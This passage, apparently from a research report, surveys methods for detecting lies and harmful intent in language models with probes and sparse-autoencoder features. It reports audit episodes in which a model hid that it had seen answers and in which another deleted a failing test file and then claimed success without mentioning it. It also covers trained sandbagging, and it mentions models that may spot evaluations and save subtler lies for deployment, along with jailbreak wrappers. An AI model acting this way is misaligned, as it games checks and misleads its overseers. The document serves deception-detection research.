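It is uncertain what either method's high scores measure. GPT-4o mini rated each turn for lying and deception, and its ratings served as labels for the probes. The deception label correlated closely with being an impostor, and crewmates almost never lied. The SAE test used the role itself as the label. Since the prompt states the role, a signal could score well by detecting "you are an impostor" without detecting any lie. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge this possibility.

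A role detector and a falsehood detector would disagree on two kinds of statement:

| Speaker and statement | Role detector | Falsehood detector |
|---|---|---|
| Impostor, false | flags | flags |
| Impostor, true | flags | does not flag |
| Crewmate, false | does not flag | flags |
| Crewmate, true | does not flag | does not flag |

Hollinsworth and colleagues built a dataset from the same game that includes all four. A judge model compared each public statement with what the player knew, and the researchers kept a statement only if two rounds of judging agreed. They excluded statements that were misleading but made no false claim. Because crewmates rarely lie, the researchers created all 1,616 false crewmate statements by replaying the situation with an instruction to assert a particular falsehood.

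Llama-3.3-70B is one of the models in this dataset, so researchers could use it to test whether the feature that scored 0.967 responds to the speaker's role or to the falsehood of the statement. The false statements from crewmates would be somewhat artificial, but without them the two explanations are hard to tell apart.

### SAE features in a laboratory's audit

Anthropic used SAE features in its 2026 audit of its own model, Claude Mythos Preview. *White-Box Interpretability*, part of an independent set of notes on the audit, describes an SAE trained on activations from about two-thirds of the way through the model's layers. Its features have labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion".

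*Section 4b*, another page of the notes, explains how Anthropic used features to search transcripts from the model's training. An automated system flagged transcripts in which features for concepts such as deception reached the 99th percentile, then grouped them and filtered them for worrying behaviour. Feature labels don't need to be as accurate for this search as for a lie detector, because a misleading label only wastes some effort, and reading the transcript can show whether anything was wrong. However, the search may miss deception that does not activate the chosen features.

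In one episode, the model accidentally found the correct answers to a task and tried to hide that it had seen them. It decided to report a confidence interval that was "tight but not implausibly tight". Anthropic found that features related to strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion were active as it did so.

This example supports the labels, but it is easier to detect than the lies in *The Secret Agenda*. The model was reasoning in writing about how not to look suspicious, so the features may have responded to the topic of the text, and a reader could have spotted the problem without them.

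In a second, more informative episode, the model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke another test, so it deleted that test's file, arguing that removing a file was different from modifying one. It later reported success without mentioning the deletion. A feature related to knowingly breaking rules activated as the model deleted the file, even though its written reasoning defended the action.

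Anthropic also applied an activation verbalizer, a tool that describes activations in ordinary language. Its descriptions referred to a grader at about 10% of the tokens, although the model never mentioned grading. No SAE feature indicated awareness of a grader. Anthropic trusts the verbalizer here and suspects that the SAE was too small to learn the relevant feature. It did not test whether this apparent awareness affected the model's behaviour.

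Both episodes are individual examples, so they do not show how often the features miss deception or activate during honest work. If Anthropic's explanation of the missing feature is right, an auditor who finds no active deception feature cannot conclude that the model is being honest.

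## Probes on sparse-autoencoder features against plain linear probes

In 2025, three research groups tested whether sparse probes on sparse-autoencoder (SAE) features transfer better than plain linear probes, mainly on Google's Gemma 2 models. The plain probes usually did as well or better. The groups were testing the idea that a plain probe can weight every entry of an activation, so it can learn many small cues that correlate with the label only in its training data. If each SAE feature represents one meaningful concept, a probe limited to the few most relevant features should learn fewer of these cues and therefore transfer better.

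*Scaling Monosemanticity*, a 2024 study of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet by Templeton and colleagues, gave this hope some support. The researchers trained the SAE only on activations from text, yet its features also responded to images. One feature responded both to general discussion of security vulnerabilities and to actual insecure code. If deception features behaved this way, an SAE trained on text about deception might also detect particular lies. But the researchers called these observations very preliminary, and the deception-labelled features described in the previous section mostly did not behave this way.

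### Building a sparse SAE probe

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, used a typical recipe. They passed the activation at a text's last token through an SAE to get the code c. For each feature i, they calculated

|mean of cᵢ over positive examples − mean of cᵢ over negative examples|

and kept the k features with the largest differences. They then fitted a logistic regression to those k values and ignored the rest of the code.

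Some invented averages for a probe that detects harmful requests show how the choice works.

| Feature | Harmful requests | Harmless requests | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 1.2 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Question marks | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Fraud | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

At k = 1 the probe uses only the weapons feature, as hoped. At k = 2 it adds the question-mark feature, because the harmless examples in this dataset happen to contain more questions. The rule ranks features by how well they separate the source examples, so it can select a spurious cue that has its own feature as easily as a relevant concept.

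A sparse probe also has less information available. The SAE computes its code from the activation, so the code cannot contain information that the activation lacks. A sparse probe can therefore outperform a plain one only if restricting it to a few features produces a better rule.

### Harmful intent and new jailbreaks

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this with probes that had to detect harmful requests in prompts to Gemma 2 9B. Some of the harmful requests came with a jailbreak, which is wording designed to make a model comply with a request it would normally refuse. A request counted as harmful even if the jailbreak worked.

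The team also put harmless wrappers around harmful text, such as a request to count the words in the question "How do I build a bomb?" A probe that only detected dangerous words would misclassify this request as harmful. The shifted test set used different sources, jailbreaks and wrappers from the training set.

| | Training set | Shifted test set |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | HarmBench (harmful), Alpaca (harmless) | AdvBench (harmful), prompts that only seem toxic, internal chat data |
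| Jailbreaks | Four, including role-play and a string of adversarial characters | Two others |
| Harmless wrappers | Count the words; ignore one instruction in a list | Repeat in capitals; list synonyms |
| Examples | 4,046 | 3,850 |

A plain linear probe at layer 20 had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training set, 1.0 on 1,014 validation examples and 0.999 on the shifted set. The best single SAE feature could not fit the training set. Probes with five or more features came much closer to the plain probe, and about 20 features were enough to fit the training data and classify new examples of the same kind almost perfectly. But these probes did distinctly worse on the shifted set. The team had instead predicted that sparse probes might do slightly worse than the plain probe on familiar data but better on unfamiliar data.

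They suspected that the SAEs lacked features specific to conversations, because Google had trained them on ordinary text laid out as user prompts, without any of the model's own replies. Fine-tuning the SAEs on real chats closed about half the gap to the plain probe. Training new SAEs entirely on chat data gave similar results, and adding the probe's own training prompts to the fine-tuning data made no significant difference. The method of choosing the features also mattered little.

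### Probing the reconstruction

A sparse probe might do badly because it uses too few features or because the SAE has already lost information. To separate these explanations, the DeepMind team trained a plain linear probe, with no limit on the number of features it could use, on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations. The figures below show how far this probe's AUROC fell below that of the probe on the original activations.

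| SAE | Training set | Validation set | Shifted set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on chats | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The losses on the shifted set are larger than they may look, because a drop of 0.048 from an AUROC of 0.999 raises the share of wrongly ranked pairs from about one in 1,000 to about one in 20.

An activation a is the sum of its reconstruction â and an error e, so a plain probe's score splits into two parts:

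w · a = w · â + w · e.

A probe on the reconstruction â does not receive e. This hardly mattered on the training data, presumably because other cues in â were enough to separate the two classes. On the shifted set, some of those cues no longer worked, and the information in e would have helped. The team concludes that the SAE discards information relevant to harmful intent.

That is probably right, but the test does not prove it. The reconstruction might still contain the information, and the probe might have failed because it learned the wrong direction from the training examples. Fitting a new probe to reconstructions of labelled target prompts would distinguish between these explanations, as refitting did earlier for the probes on role-play. Either way, allowing more features would not fully solve the problem.

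### Results across 113 datasets

Because a single task might happen to suit plain probes, Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no classification datasets, on subjects from grammar and news headlines to athletes' sports. They asked whether a researcher who already had five ordinary methods would benefit from adding sparse SAE probes. For each dataset, they chose the method with the best validation score and recorded its AUROC on separate test examples.

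An SAE probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 datasets, but including SAE probes among the candidates slightly lowered the average test score. SAE probes also gave no average advantage on harder versions of the task, with as few as two training examples, unbalanced classes, or randomly reversed labels.

Kantamneni and colleagues compared one SAE probe with plain logistic regression in eight further tests, where the inputs changed between training and testing. Three tests changed the language of the text, three altered people's names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters, and two used harder versions of grammar and reasoning tasks. Logistic regression generally transferred better than the SAE probe.

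Researchers at Anthropic had earlier reported that SAE probes were slightly better than plain probes at detecting prompts about biological weapons when they used each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues found that taking the highest value in this way raised the share of datasets on which SAE probes won from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the plain probes in that comparison still read only the last token. Adding a plain probe that could learn which tokens to use reduced the SAE share to 8.7%.

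Newer SAE designs did only slightly better than old ones, and the difference was not statistically significant. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) later tested a different sparse-coding method on the same 113 tasks, probing with the best one or five features. The method's features were more consistent between training runs, but its probing scores only came close to those of the strongest SAEs.

### Removing features that look spurious

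Unlike the entries of an activation, SAE features come with descriptions, so a researcher can discard those that look irrelevant. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on three of the tasks where SAE probes transferred badly. They took the eight features with the largest differences and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet describe them. They then had OpenAI's o1 rank the descriptions by relevance, telling it to rank features low if they seemed unlikely to generalize to the shifted data. This resembles the method discussed earlier of selecting principal components by their descriptions.

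If spurious features were the main problem, a probe using only the top-ranked feature should transfer better than one using all eight. It did on two tasks, but AUROC rose by only 0.024 and 0.052. Removing features did not help on the third task, recognising politicians, apparently because the probe needed all eight.

One of the successful tasks shows why the gains were so small. The probe had to detect whether a text contained the phrase "living room", and the shifted examples were in French.

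| Feature description, abridged | o1's rank | AUROC, English | AUROC, French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living rooms or parlours | 1 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Indoor locations and times of day | 2 | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| Technical terms and components | 7 | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| Laboratory equipment | 8 | 0.73 | 0.65 |

The top-ranked feature had an accurate description and worked almost perfectly in English. The researchers translated "living room" into 15 languages and found that the feature was most active on the English phrase and inactive on the French one. It represented the English words, or something close to them, and pruning could not make it work in French. The ranking was also unreliable, since the feature for laboratory equipment came last but had the highest AUROC on the French text.

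*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) found that features can also fail on much smaller changes. It studied SAEs that keep only the k highest-scoring features for each token. Suppose an SAE keeps two features, and a fraud feature ranks second with a score of 3.1, while the third feature scores 3.0. A paraphrase that swaps these two scores turns the fraud feature off, although its score has barely changed. The distance from the cut-off predicted such failures, which were concentrated in rare features. A deception feature might well be rare. The SAEs for Gemma 2 instead give each feature its own threshold, so competition for a fixed number of places cannot explain the results above.

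### Answerable and unanswerable questions

A concept more abstract than the phrase "living room" might have a feature that works in many settings. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) tested whether Gemma 2 has features for answerability (whether a question can be answered from the available information). They used 2,000 examples from SQuAD, in which each question follows a passage that may or may not contain the answer. They searched for single features that predicted answerability and fitted plain probes to the same data.

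On new SQuAD questions, the best features were about 80% accurate and the plain probes about 90%. The researchers then applied both to four other datasets, without choosing new features:

- IDK, which has questions about short passages, similar to SQuAD
- BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions about a passage
- equations, some of which contain a variable with no given value
- celebrities, where the prompt asks for the age of either a famous person or an unknown one

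At layer 31, several features and the plain probe did well on the equations. A few features matched the plain probe on IDK. On celebrities, the plain probe did badly, while a few features did considerably better. But the features failed on BoolQ, and most results were worse at layer 20. Fitting both methods on BoolQ instead of SQuAD made transfer much less reliable.

At layer 20, Heindrich and colleagues found features that worked on BoolQ, equations and celebrities, where the features selected using SQuAD examples had failed. A researcher would need labels from the new dataset to find such features, as with the two that transferred to *Among Us*. Combining several features improved accuracy on SQuAD, but on the other datasets it did no better than the best single feature.

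These results favour SAEs more than the harmful-intent results do, because single features sometimes transferred where the plain probe did not. But the researchers examined many features and only one kind of plain probe, so some features would probably have done well on a given dataset by chance.

### Whether the model has the concept

Gemma may have no single concept of harmful intent for an SAE to find. The people who write and label the requests decide what counts as harmful, and their rule may combine many of the model's concepts in a complicated way. A plain probe can fit such a rule by combining any number of directions, which a sparse probe can't do. But Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out that the plain probe's almost perfect transfer would be surprising if the label were that arbitrary.

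In an online discussion of the study, Marks argued that sparse probes are a poor test of SAEs. Even an SAE that split activations perfectly into meaningful concepts might not give sparse probes an advantage, because a rule based on a few concepts may not transfer better than one based on many. On this view, the negative results are evidence against the general idea that rules based on fewer concepts transfer better, not against SAEs in particular.

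A member of the DeepMind team replied that a slightly lower score would have been acceptable, but that such a clear gap suggests the SAEs did not find the right concept. The drop in probe performance on SAE reconstructions supports this reply, since it appeared even when the probe could use every feature. Still, Marks's objection applies to the k-sparse results, which alone cannot distinguish a bad SAE from a bad assumption about sparsity.

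Marks thinks a fairer test would have a person choose which features a probe may use, based on what the features mean. The pruning experiment came close to this, with a language model in place of the person, and it recovered only a small part of the loss.

### New combinations of concepts

An SAE could also learn the right concepts but fail to detect them in unfamiliar combinations. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, using artificial activations for which they knew the true concepts. They assumed that a model represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions, with only a few concepts present at a time.

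The three decoder directions from the SAE example in the previous section show why this is hard for a linear probe. Let concepts 1, 2 and 3 have directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) and strengths z₁, z₂ and z₃. A probe's score is then

w · a = z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + z₃(0.6w₁ + 0.8w₂).

For a probe to detect only concept 1, the last two terms must be zero. That requires w₂ = 0 and then w₁ = 0, so the probe would give every activation a score of zero. The direction w = (4, −3), for example, ignores concept 3, but its score, 4z₁ − 3z₂, still depends on concept 2.

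A probe may still do well on its training data if concept 1 always appears there with concept 2, much like the coinciding labels described earlier. It may then fail when concept 1 appears with concept 3, which the researchers call a compositional shift. A method that first identified the concepts present could avoid this problem, and SAEs are supposed to identify them.

In the experiments, SAEs also failed on new combinations. One possible cause was the encoder, which computes the code in a single step and might rely on combinations it saw in training. Barin-Pacela and colleagues replaced it with an algorithm that searches for the best sparse code for each activation separately, but kept the directions the SAE had learned. The change made little difference. When they gave the same algorithm the true directions, a classifier on its codes reached about 97% accuracy on new combinations, even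 with 10,000 concepts. The main problem was therefore the learned directions rather than how the SAE inferred the code.

An older method of learning the directions beat plain probes on new combinations, by 92% to 83%, when there were at most 500 concepts. It did worse than plain probes when there were many more, as is likely in a language model. On real activations from Gemma 2 2B, it averaged 95.8% accuracy on eight text-classification tasks, compared with 95.6% for plain probes and 94.6% for an SAE. Those tasks had no shift between training and test data, so the explanation remains untested on real language, but it suggests that a better dictionary could help and that plain probes have a weakness the tests on harmful intent may not have exposed.

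### Massive activations

Measures of SAE quality can hide how much information an SAE discards. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) examined ten language models in which a few very large values dominate the activations. In the middle layers, 70% to 99.9% of the variation lay along a single direction.

Let p be the share of variation along that direction. If an SAE rebuilds the direction almost perfectly, then

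unexplained share of the rest ≈ total unexplained share / (1 − p).

When the dominant direction accounts for 99% of the total variation, an SAE that leaves only 0.3% of the total unexplained would miss 30% of the variation outside that direction. On Qwen-2.5-7B, Delisle and Tan trained SAEs that explained 99.96% of the total variation but missed 33% of the variation outside the dominant direction. Any signal of deception outside that direction could be in the part the SAEs missed.

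The dominant direction also affects which features look important. A GPT-2 experiment ranked features by how much removing each one worsened the model's predictions. On average, 47 of the top 50 features had no close match in an SAE trained from a different random start. Many of these features were pieces of the dominant direction, which each SAE had divided up differently.

This probably does not explain why sparse probes did badly on Gemma 2. The two Gemma 2 models were the least affected of the ten, and most of their top features recurred between runs. Delisle and Tan also trained SAEs with the dominant direction removed and fitted probes to 20 features on four ordinary classification tasks. Average accuracy changed by less than one percentage point on every model. The problem could matter more for someone who picks a deception feature from a Qwen SAE by looking for one whose removal has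 a large effect.

### From harmful intent to honesty

The plain probe's 0.999 doesn't show how well such probes detect lies, because neither harmful intent nor answerability is the same as honesty. Harmful intent is in the user's request, which often mentions weapons, drugs or malware, while a lie is in the model's reply and may look just like a true statement. The plain deception probes described earlier often did far worse under a shift.

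Answerability is closer to honesty, because a false "I don't know" is a lie only if the model knows the answer. But a feature that indicated whether the model could answer would not show whether it answered truthfully. Although the 113 datasets included TruthfulQA, none of the eight tests under distribution shift concerned truth or deception.

The case against assuming that fewer features mean better transfer does carry over to deception. An SAE discards part of every activation whatever the probe is for, and a deception feature could be as narrow as the one for living rooms. The limited evidence on deception also supports it. The DeepMind team reports that researchers at Apollo Research found that plain probes did better than SAE probes on deceptive behaviour, which agrees with *Beyond Liars' Bench* in the previous section. The size of the gap is much less certain, and the best feature in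 *Among Us* shows that a single feature can sometimes transfer very well.

### Finding flaws in the training data

SAEs were more useful for checking the data than for classifying it. In an early version of the harmful-intent experiment, one of the features that best separated the two classes responded to question marks. The DeepMind team found that the harmless set contained questions, while every harmful example was an instruction. They corrected this and other formatting differences before running the comparison. The plain probe would presumably have learned the same cue, so it benefited from the correction too, and its lead over the SAE probes was partly due to the problem the SAE had revealed being fixed.

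Kantamneni and colleagues had similar successes. In a dataset of human and AI-written text, a feature that responded mainly to punctuation had an AUROC of 0.82, because the AI texts tended to end with a full stop and the human texts with a space. In a well-known grammar dataset, a feature for ungrammatical text conflicted with many of the labels, and those labels were often questionable. When three language models judged 1,000 of the sentences, their majority vote differed from the original label for about a quarter of them.

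Plain probes could find both flaws. When the researchers ran the human-or-AI probe over millions of tokens of other text, it responded most strongly to punctuation. On the grammar dataset, the sentences where a plain probe disagreed most confidently with the label were mostly ungrammatical. SAEs were still more convenient, because descriptions of their features already existed. SAEs can also separate cues that a plain probe combines into one score, which may hide the weaker ones.

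A classifier can still use a cue after someone has found it. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) reports that classifiers for malicious prompts learned shortcuts from their datasets whether they used SAE features or the original activations. Someone still has to read the feature descriptions and repair the data. For a deception probe, that might mean checking whether the leading features concern the instruction to lie or the lie itself. This check does not require an SAE for the monitored model. The flaws are in the dataset's text, so an SAE for a smaller model may reveal them.

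## What a transfer score shows about inputs nobody has tested

Suppose the developer of the electronics shop's sales assistant has a probe with an average AUROC of 0.95 on several kinds of lie that were absent from its training data. The developer concludes that the probe will catch the assistant when it deceives customers. That conclusion requires five further claims:

1. The probe got its score without help from the labels of the test sets.
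2. It ranked replies by deception, not by something that accompanied deception in those sets.
3. The replies labelled as lies really were lies.
4. The assistant's lies will resemble the tested ones in whatever respect the probe depends on.
5. The threshold chosen in testing will still work.

Cooney sketches a similar argument for a higher-stakes claim, that the probability that a model believes it has a goal of escaping its developer's control is less than 5%. The argument combines the share of lies a detector misses in tests with assumptions about how that share carries over to deployment. Cooney does not expect anyone can currently make this argument with high confidence.

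### Where target labels enter a score

Besides the choices of layer and sign described earlier, target labels can enter through the choice of components, SAE features or training run.

| Choice | Example | Without target labels |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | Canavan and colleagues read the layer where CCS did best on labelled mathematics problems | Scores would probably fall, by an unknown amount |
| Sign | CCS evaluations keep the better of the two signs | A direction scoring 0.8 would score 0.2 half the time if a coin toss chose the sign |
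| Components | *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* searched for components that transferred | 0.929 falls to 0.881 with components chosen from descriptions, or 0.706 with no selection |
| SAE feature | The best of ten features in *Among Us* scored 0.967 | A random choice among the ten would average 0.58 |
| Training run | Some plots in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* show the best of 64 runs on the test set | Scores would fall to those of a typical run |

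Even the 0.706 may be slightly optimistic, because Yoo and Skapars chose layer 15 based on Ying and colleagues' finding that probes at that layer transferred best between domains.

Reporting only the best run can also inflate a transfer score. The highest of 64 independent, normally distributed scores is on average about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean. If AUROC varied across 64 such runs with a standard deviation of 0.02, reporting the best one would add almost 0.05 on average. The audit study's plots of transfer to new lies show averages, so this problem does not affect them.

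Developers can avoid such leaks by making every choice on data separate from the test set. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The team trained each kind of probe from 100 random starting points and kept the run with the lowest error on validation data. The validation and test sets shared no prompts and came from different distributions. Another run often did much better on the test sets than the one they kept, so choosing by test score would have made the probes look better than they were.

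### Controls

A score without leaks could still come from something other than deception. Four controls help to identify what a probe has picked up.

A random probe shows how much of a score comes from the test's design, as in Roger's tests of CCS.

A probe trained on labelled target examples, like the supervised ceiling described earlier, shows whether a better direction exists. If that probe also scores poorly, different training data probably won't help the transferred probe much.

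A text-only classifier shows whether reading activations was necessary. The audit study trained small neural networks to detect instructed lies by four open models. Given only word counts from the question and the reply, the networks had AUROCs from 0.78 on Mistral to 0.91 on Gemma. Access to activations raised AUROC by 0.21 on Mistral but only 0.08 on Gemma. Word counts ignore word order, so a text classifier that used it might narrow the gap.

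Adding a distractor, such as the random opinions in the earlier experiments, tests whether a probe follows a prominent feature. The test covers only the distractors that somebody thought to add.

### Held-out types of lie

Liars' Bench, which Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues released in 2025, contains several types of lie, including lies that follow an instruction and lies from models fine-tuned to lie. Researchers can therefore train a probe on one type and test it on others. According to Cooney, activation probes and a classifier based on unrelated follow-up questions both performed near chance in many of the benchmark's settings.

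*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* trained its networks on instructed lies about simple facts and applied them, without refitting, to three other types:

- denying knowledge of an answer to a user who has stated a harmful intent
- choosing a wrong answer under similar pressure
- claiming the opposite of an established self-description, in a "convincing game"

With the most data and full access to activations, AUROC averaged 0.99 on the instructed lies and 0.67 on the new types. On Llama, the drop ranged from 0.18 on the convincing game to 0.49 on wrong choices, where the score was no better than chance. The networks may have transferred best to the convincing game because its prompts can also tell the model to lie.

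A benchmark's average score therefore depends on which lies its designers included. Thousands of test replies give a precise estimate of how the probe will perform on new replies of the same types, but three types of lie provide only three observations about how it handles a new type. The shop's developer would need to know how closely the assistant's lies resemble each of the three tested types.

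Transfer scores held steady up to about 560 training examples and then declined, while scores on instructed lies kept rising, so ordinary validation would not have revealed the decline. The declines were small, averaging 0.015 to 0.028, and there were exceptions. Giving the networks activations as well as eight numbers that summarised the reply's word probabilities also made transfer slightly worse on wrong choices. The researchers suggest that the networks used the extra information to specialise in instructed lies.

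Cooney tested a different shift, from lies requested by a prompt to lies a model has been trained to tell. The trained models had a hidden behaviour, such as deliberately failing mathematics questions written in English, and denied it when asked. Balanced accuracy in the table is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies passed, so 0.50 is chance. All figures are medians.

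| Detector | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on instructed pairs | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated follow-up questions | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The trained lies differed from the prompted ones in subject as well as origin. To separate these two effects, Cooney gave models without the fine-tuning a prompt describing one of the hidden behaviours, a secret belief about the user's gender. The probe trained on instructed pairs was still close to chance, so it failed on this kind of lie even without fine-tuning. The "did you lie?" probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the prompted version, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its drop on the trained one.

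### Doubtful labels and artificial tests

A low transfer score can also come from bad labels. Smith and colleagues examined an early version of the Liars' Bench test in which a model chooses a wrong answer under pressure. The user claims that the correct answer would help build a biological weapon and demands a single letter in reply. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then openly explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. Comparing that letter with the model's usual answer would label the reply as a lie, although the model was hardly deceiving anyone. Kretschmar and colleagues have since revised the dataset, and other models may respond differently. But Cooney also reports mislabelled examples in this setting, so label errors may explain part of the probes' near-chance scores on it.

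Even correct labels may cover the wrong kind of deception. Smith and colleagues distinguish tactical deception, which depends on what the deceiver thinks another person believes, from conditioned deception, a learned response to a cue. For example, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may have no representation of Alice's beliefs. A detector might catch one kind and miss the other, so its score on conditioned lies, whether high or low, would not settle how it performs on tactical ones.

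To prove that a model is lying, researchers have to show that it believes something other than what it says, which is itself a form of lie detection. As Cooney points out, a test set with verified labels can therefore contain only lies that some method can already expose in some setting. In Cooney's tests, a language model that read the trained models' reasoning had the highest balanced accuracy, 0.82, partly because Cooney had used the same reasoning to verify their beliefs. Such a test would not include lies that leave no trace in a model's reasoning.

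Models may also recognise the tests. Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether system prompts from the MASK benchmark were likely to occur in real use. All except Gemma rated most groups of these prompts as much less plausible than prompts from real applications. When asked who had probably written them, Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed an AI safety researcher. The questions may have drawn attention to how artificial the prompts were, so a model might not notice this without being asked.

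*From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) warns that standard benchmarks may not elicit strategic deception at all if models notice they are being evaluated. Cooney raises the possibility that a capable model could tell easily detectable lies during an evaluation and save subtler ones for deployment, but knows of no direct study of this in lie detection. Training may also put more pressure on a frontier model to evade detection than a research team can reproduce with its smaller budget.

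### A good ranking with a useless threshold

Suppose the assistant writes 100,000 replies, 100 of them deceptive, and the probe flags 95 of the deceptive ones. If it also flags 1% of the 99,900 honest replies, there are 999 false alarms. The precision, meaning the share of flagged replies that are deceptive, is then

95 / (95 + 999) ≈ 9%.

If the false alarm rate is 5%, the 99,900 honest replies produce 4,995 false alarms, and the precision is about 2%. For half the flagged replies to be deceptive, the false alarm rate would have to be below 0.1%. Testing such a low rate takes many honest examples, because a probe with no false alarms in 3,000 independent honest replies could still have a true false alarm rate of about 0.1%.

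The problem doesn't show up in a test set where half the replies are lies. On that set, a detector that catches 95% of lies and wrongly flags 1% of honest replies would have a precision of 99%.

The false alarm rate can also change while the ranking stays the same. Suppose the scores of honest and deceptive replies follow normal distributions, each with a standard deviation of 1. The developer sets the threshold so that the probe catches 95% of lies with 1% false alarms, which implies an AUROC of 0.998. In deployment, a new topic or writing style adds the same amount to every score.

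| Change in every score | AUROC | Lies caught, of 100 | False alarms, of 99,900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.998 | 36 | about 1 |
| −1 | 0.998 | 74 | 44 |
| 0 | 0.998 | 95 | 999 |
| +1 | 0.998 | nearly 100 | about 9,200 |

A lower threshold would restore the original performance in the first two rows, and a higher one would restore it in the last. But the developer would have to notice that the scores had moved, and a fall in the number of alarms could also mean that the assistant had become more honest.

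Cooney's results on trained models show a similar gap between ranking and detection. The probe trained on instructed pairs and the "did you lie?" probe both had a median AUROC of 0.75, but their balanced accuracies were 0.52 and 0.65 at thresholds Cooney set to flag 1% of ordinary replies. A balanced accuracy of 0.52 could mean that a probe caught 5% of lies with 1% false alarms, or 99% of lies with 95% false alarms. The threshold would need to be lowered in the first case and raised in the second.

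Even how the threshold is calculated can change a result substantially. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies at a false alarm rate of 1%. Cooney found that the team's code had set the threshold using individual token scores pooled across all the ordinary replies, although the probe judged each reply by its average score. With a threshold based on the averages, the probe caught 73.2%. The two thresholds could differ because long replies dominate the pooled tokens, while a short reply with a high average counts as a full false alarm.

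### Probes in production

Google has deployed probes in Gemini to detect cyberattack requests, not lies. Kramár and colleagues set the probes' thresholds to minimise a weighted error on validation data. They weighted the error rate on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as the share of attacks missed, because attacks are rare. They gave the least weight to false alarms on harmless security questions that resembled attacks.

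All the test sets differed from the training and validation data, and the change in length caused the most trouble. Kramár and colleagues trained most of the probes on short prompts and tested them on prompts, mostly computer code, that could run to about a million tokens. The results depended on how a probe combined its token scores.

| How the probe combines token scores | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long ordinary prompts |
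|---|---|---|---|
| Averages all tokens (linear probe) | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Adds the highest scores from 20 learned scoring rules | 9.5% | 0% | 82.1% |
| Takes the highest average over any ten neighbouring tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |

A short attack hardly changes the average score over hundreds of thousands of tokens, so the linear probe missed nearly all of the attacks in long prompts. Using the highest token score instead causes false alarms, because a long harmless prompt has many more chances to contain a token that scores high by accident. Averaging over small windows largely avoids both problems. The probe that did this was also non-linear and learned how much weight to give each token. It still missed 42% of attacks that Gemini had rewritten as stories.

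Training another probe directly on long prompts also worked, but cost 22 times as much. The researchers could diagnose the failure only because they could insert known attacks into long prompts.

They also tried relying on the probe alone when its score was very high or very low, and passing the remaining 8% of cases to a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. This combination had a lower error than either method alone, although these estimates were very uncertain. It could make the false alarms in the shop example manageable if the second model can check the flagged replies against the product sheet. It would help less with claims that nobody can check, because the second model might have no better evidence than the probe.

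### How failures come to light

A supervised honesty probe has a fixed direction, so researchers can score the same probe on any new set of labelled lies. They found the failures on Liars' Bench this way. A developer could then add the missing type of lie to the training data and test the probe on another type. Repeating this can rule out probes that fail on known lies, but it will not cover every possible lie.

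Label-free methods are harder to check where they are most useful. When a researcher fits CCS to questions that nobody can answer, the result is a new direction that cannot be scored without labels. A good score on labelled questions shows that the procedure worked there, but with a different direction. The researcher could freeze that earlier direction and score it on more labelled sets, like a supervised probe, but would then lose the advantage of fitting to the target questions.

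A partial remedy is to mix questions with known answers into the target set, fit CCS to all of them without labels, and score it on the ones with known answers. This could reveal that the direction CCS finds follows political leaning or some other prominent feature. However, the questions with known answers have to resemble the others, because a feature that affects only the others would go unnoticed.

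Supervised probes have a similar problem, since their scores on labelled shifts don't guarantee how well they will work on unlabelled inputs. With a supervised probe, however, the developer has tested the direction that will be used.

### Agreement between supervised and label-free signals

A developer might hope to check a label-free signal against a supervised one. If each is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, they are both right on 64% of yes-or-no questions and both wrong on 4%. When they agree, the chance that they are right is therefore

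0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04) ≈ 94%.

But if both follow the same feature, they always agree, so agreement leaves the chance that they are right at 80%. If they follow a shared feature on a random half of the questions and make independent errors on the rest, they agree on 84% of questions and are both right on 72%, so agreement raises the chance to about 86%.

These figures are averages over questions where the shared feature usually matches the truth. On a question where it doesn't match, both signals will give a wrong answer with high confidence. In Canavan and colleagues' tests on political statements, CCS and the easy-to-hard probe both tracked political leaning more closely than factual correctness. A developer who counted their agreement as independent evidence would have become more confident in a judgement that was partly political.

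Two signals trained by different methods are not necessarily independent, because both read the same model's activations, often at the same layer and from the same contrast pairs. A developer can measure how often both are wrong on the same labelled questions, especially questions where the truth and a feature the signals may be tracking instead give opposite answers. If they are rarely wrong together on those questions, their agreement on similar questions is stronger evidence that they are right.

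Disagreement between two signals is useful whether or not the signals are independent. If they produce opposite results on a yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong, so the developer can send those replies for review.
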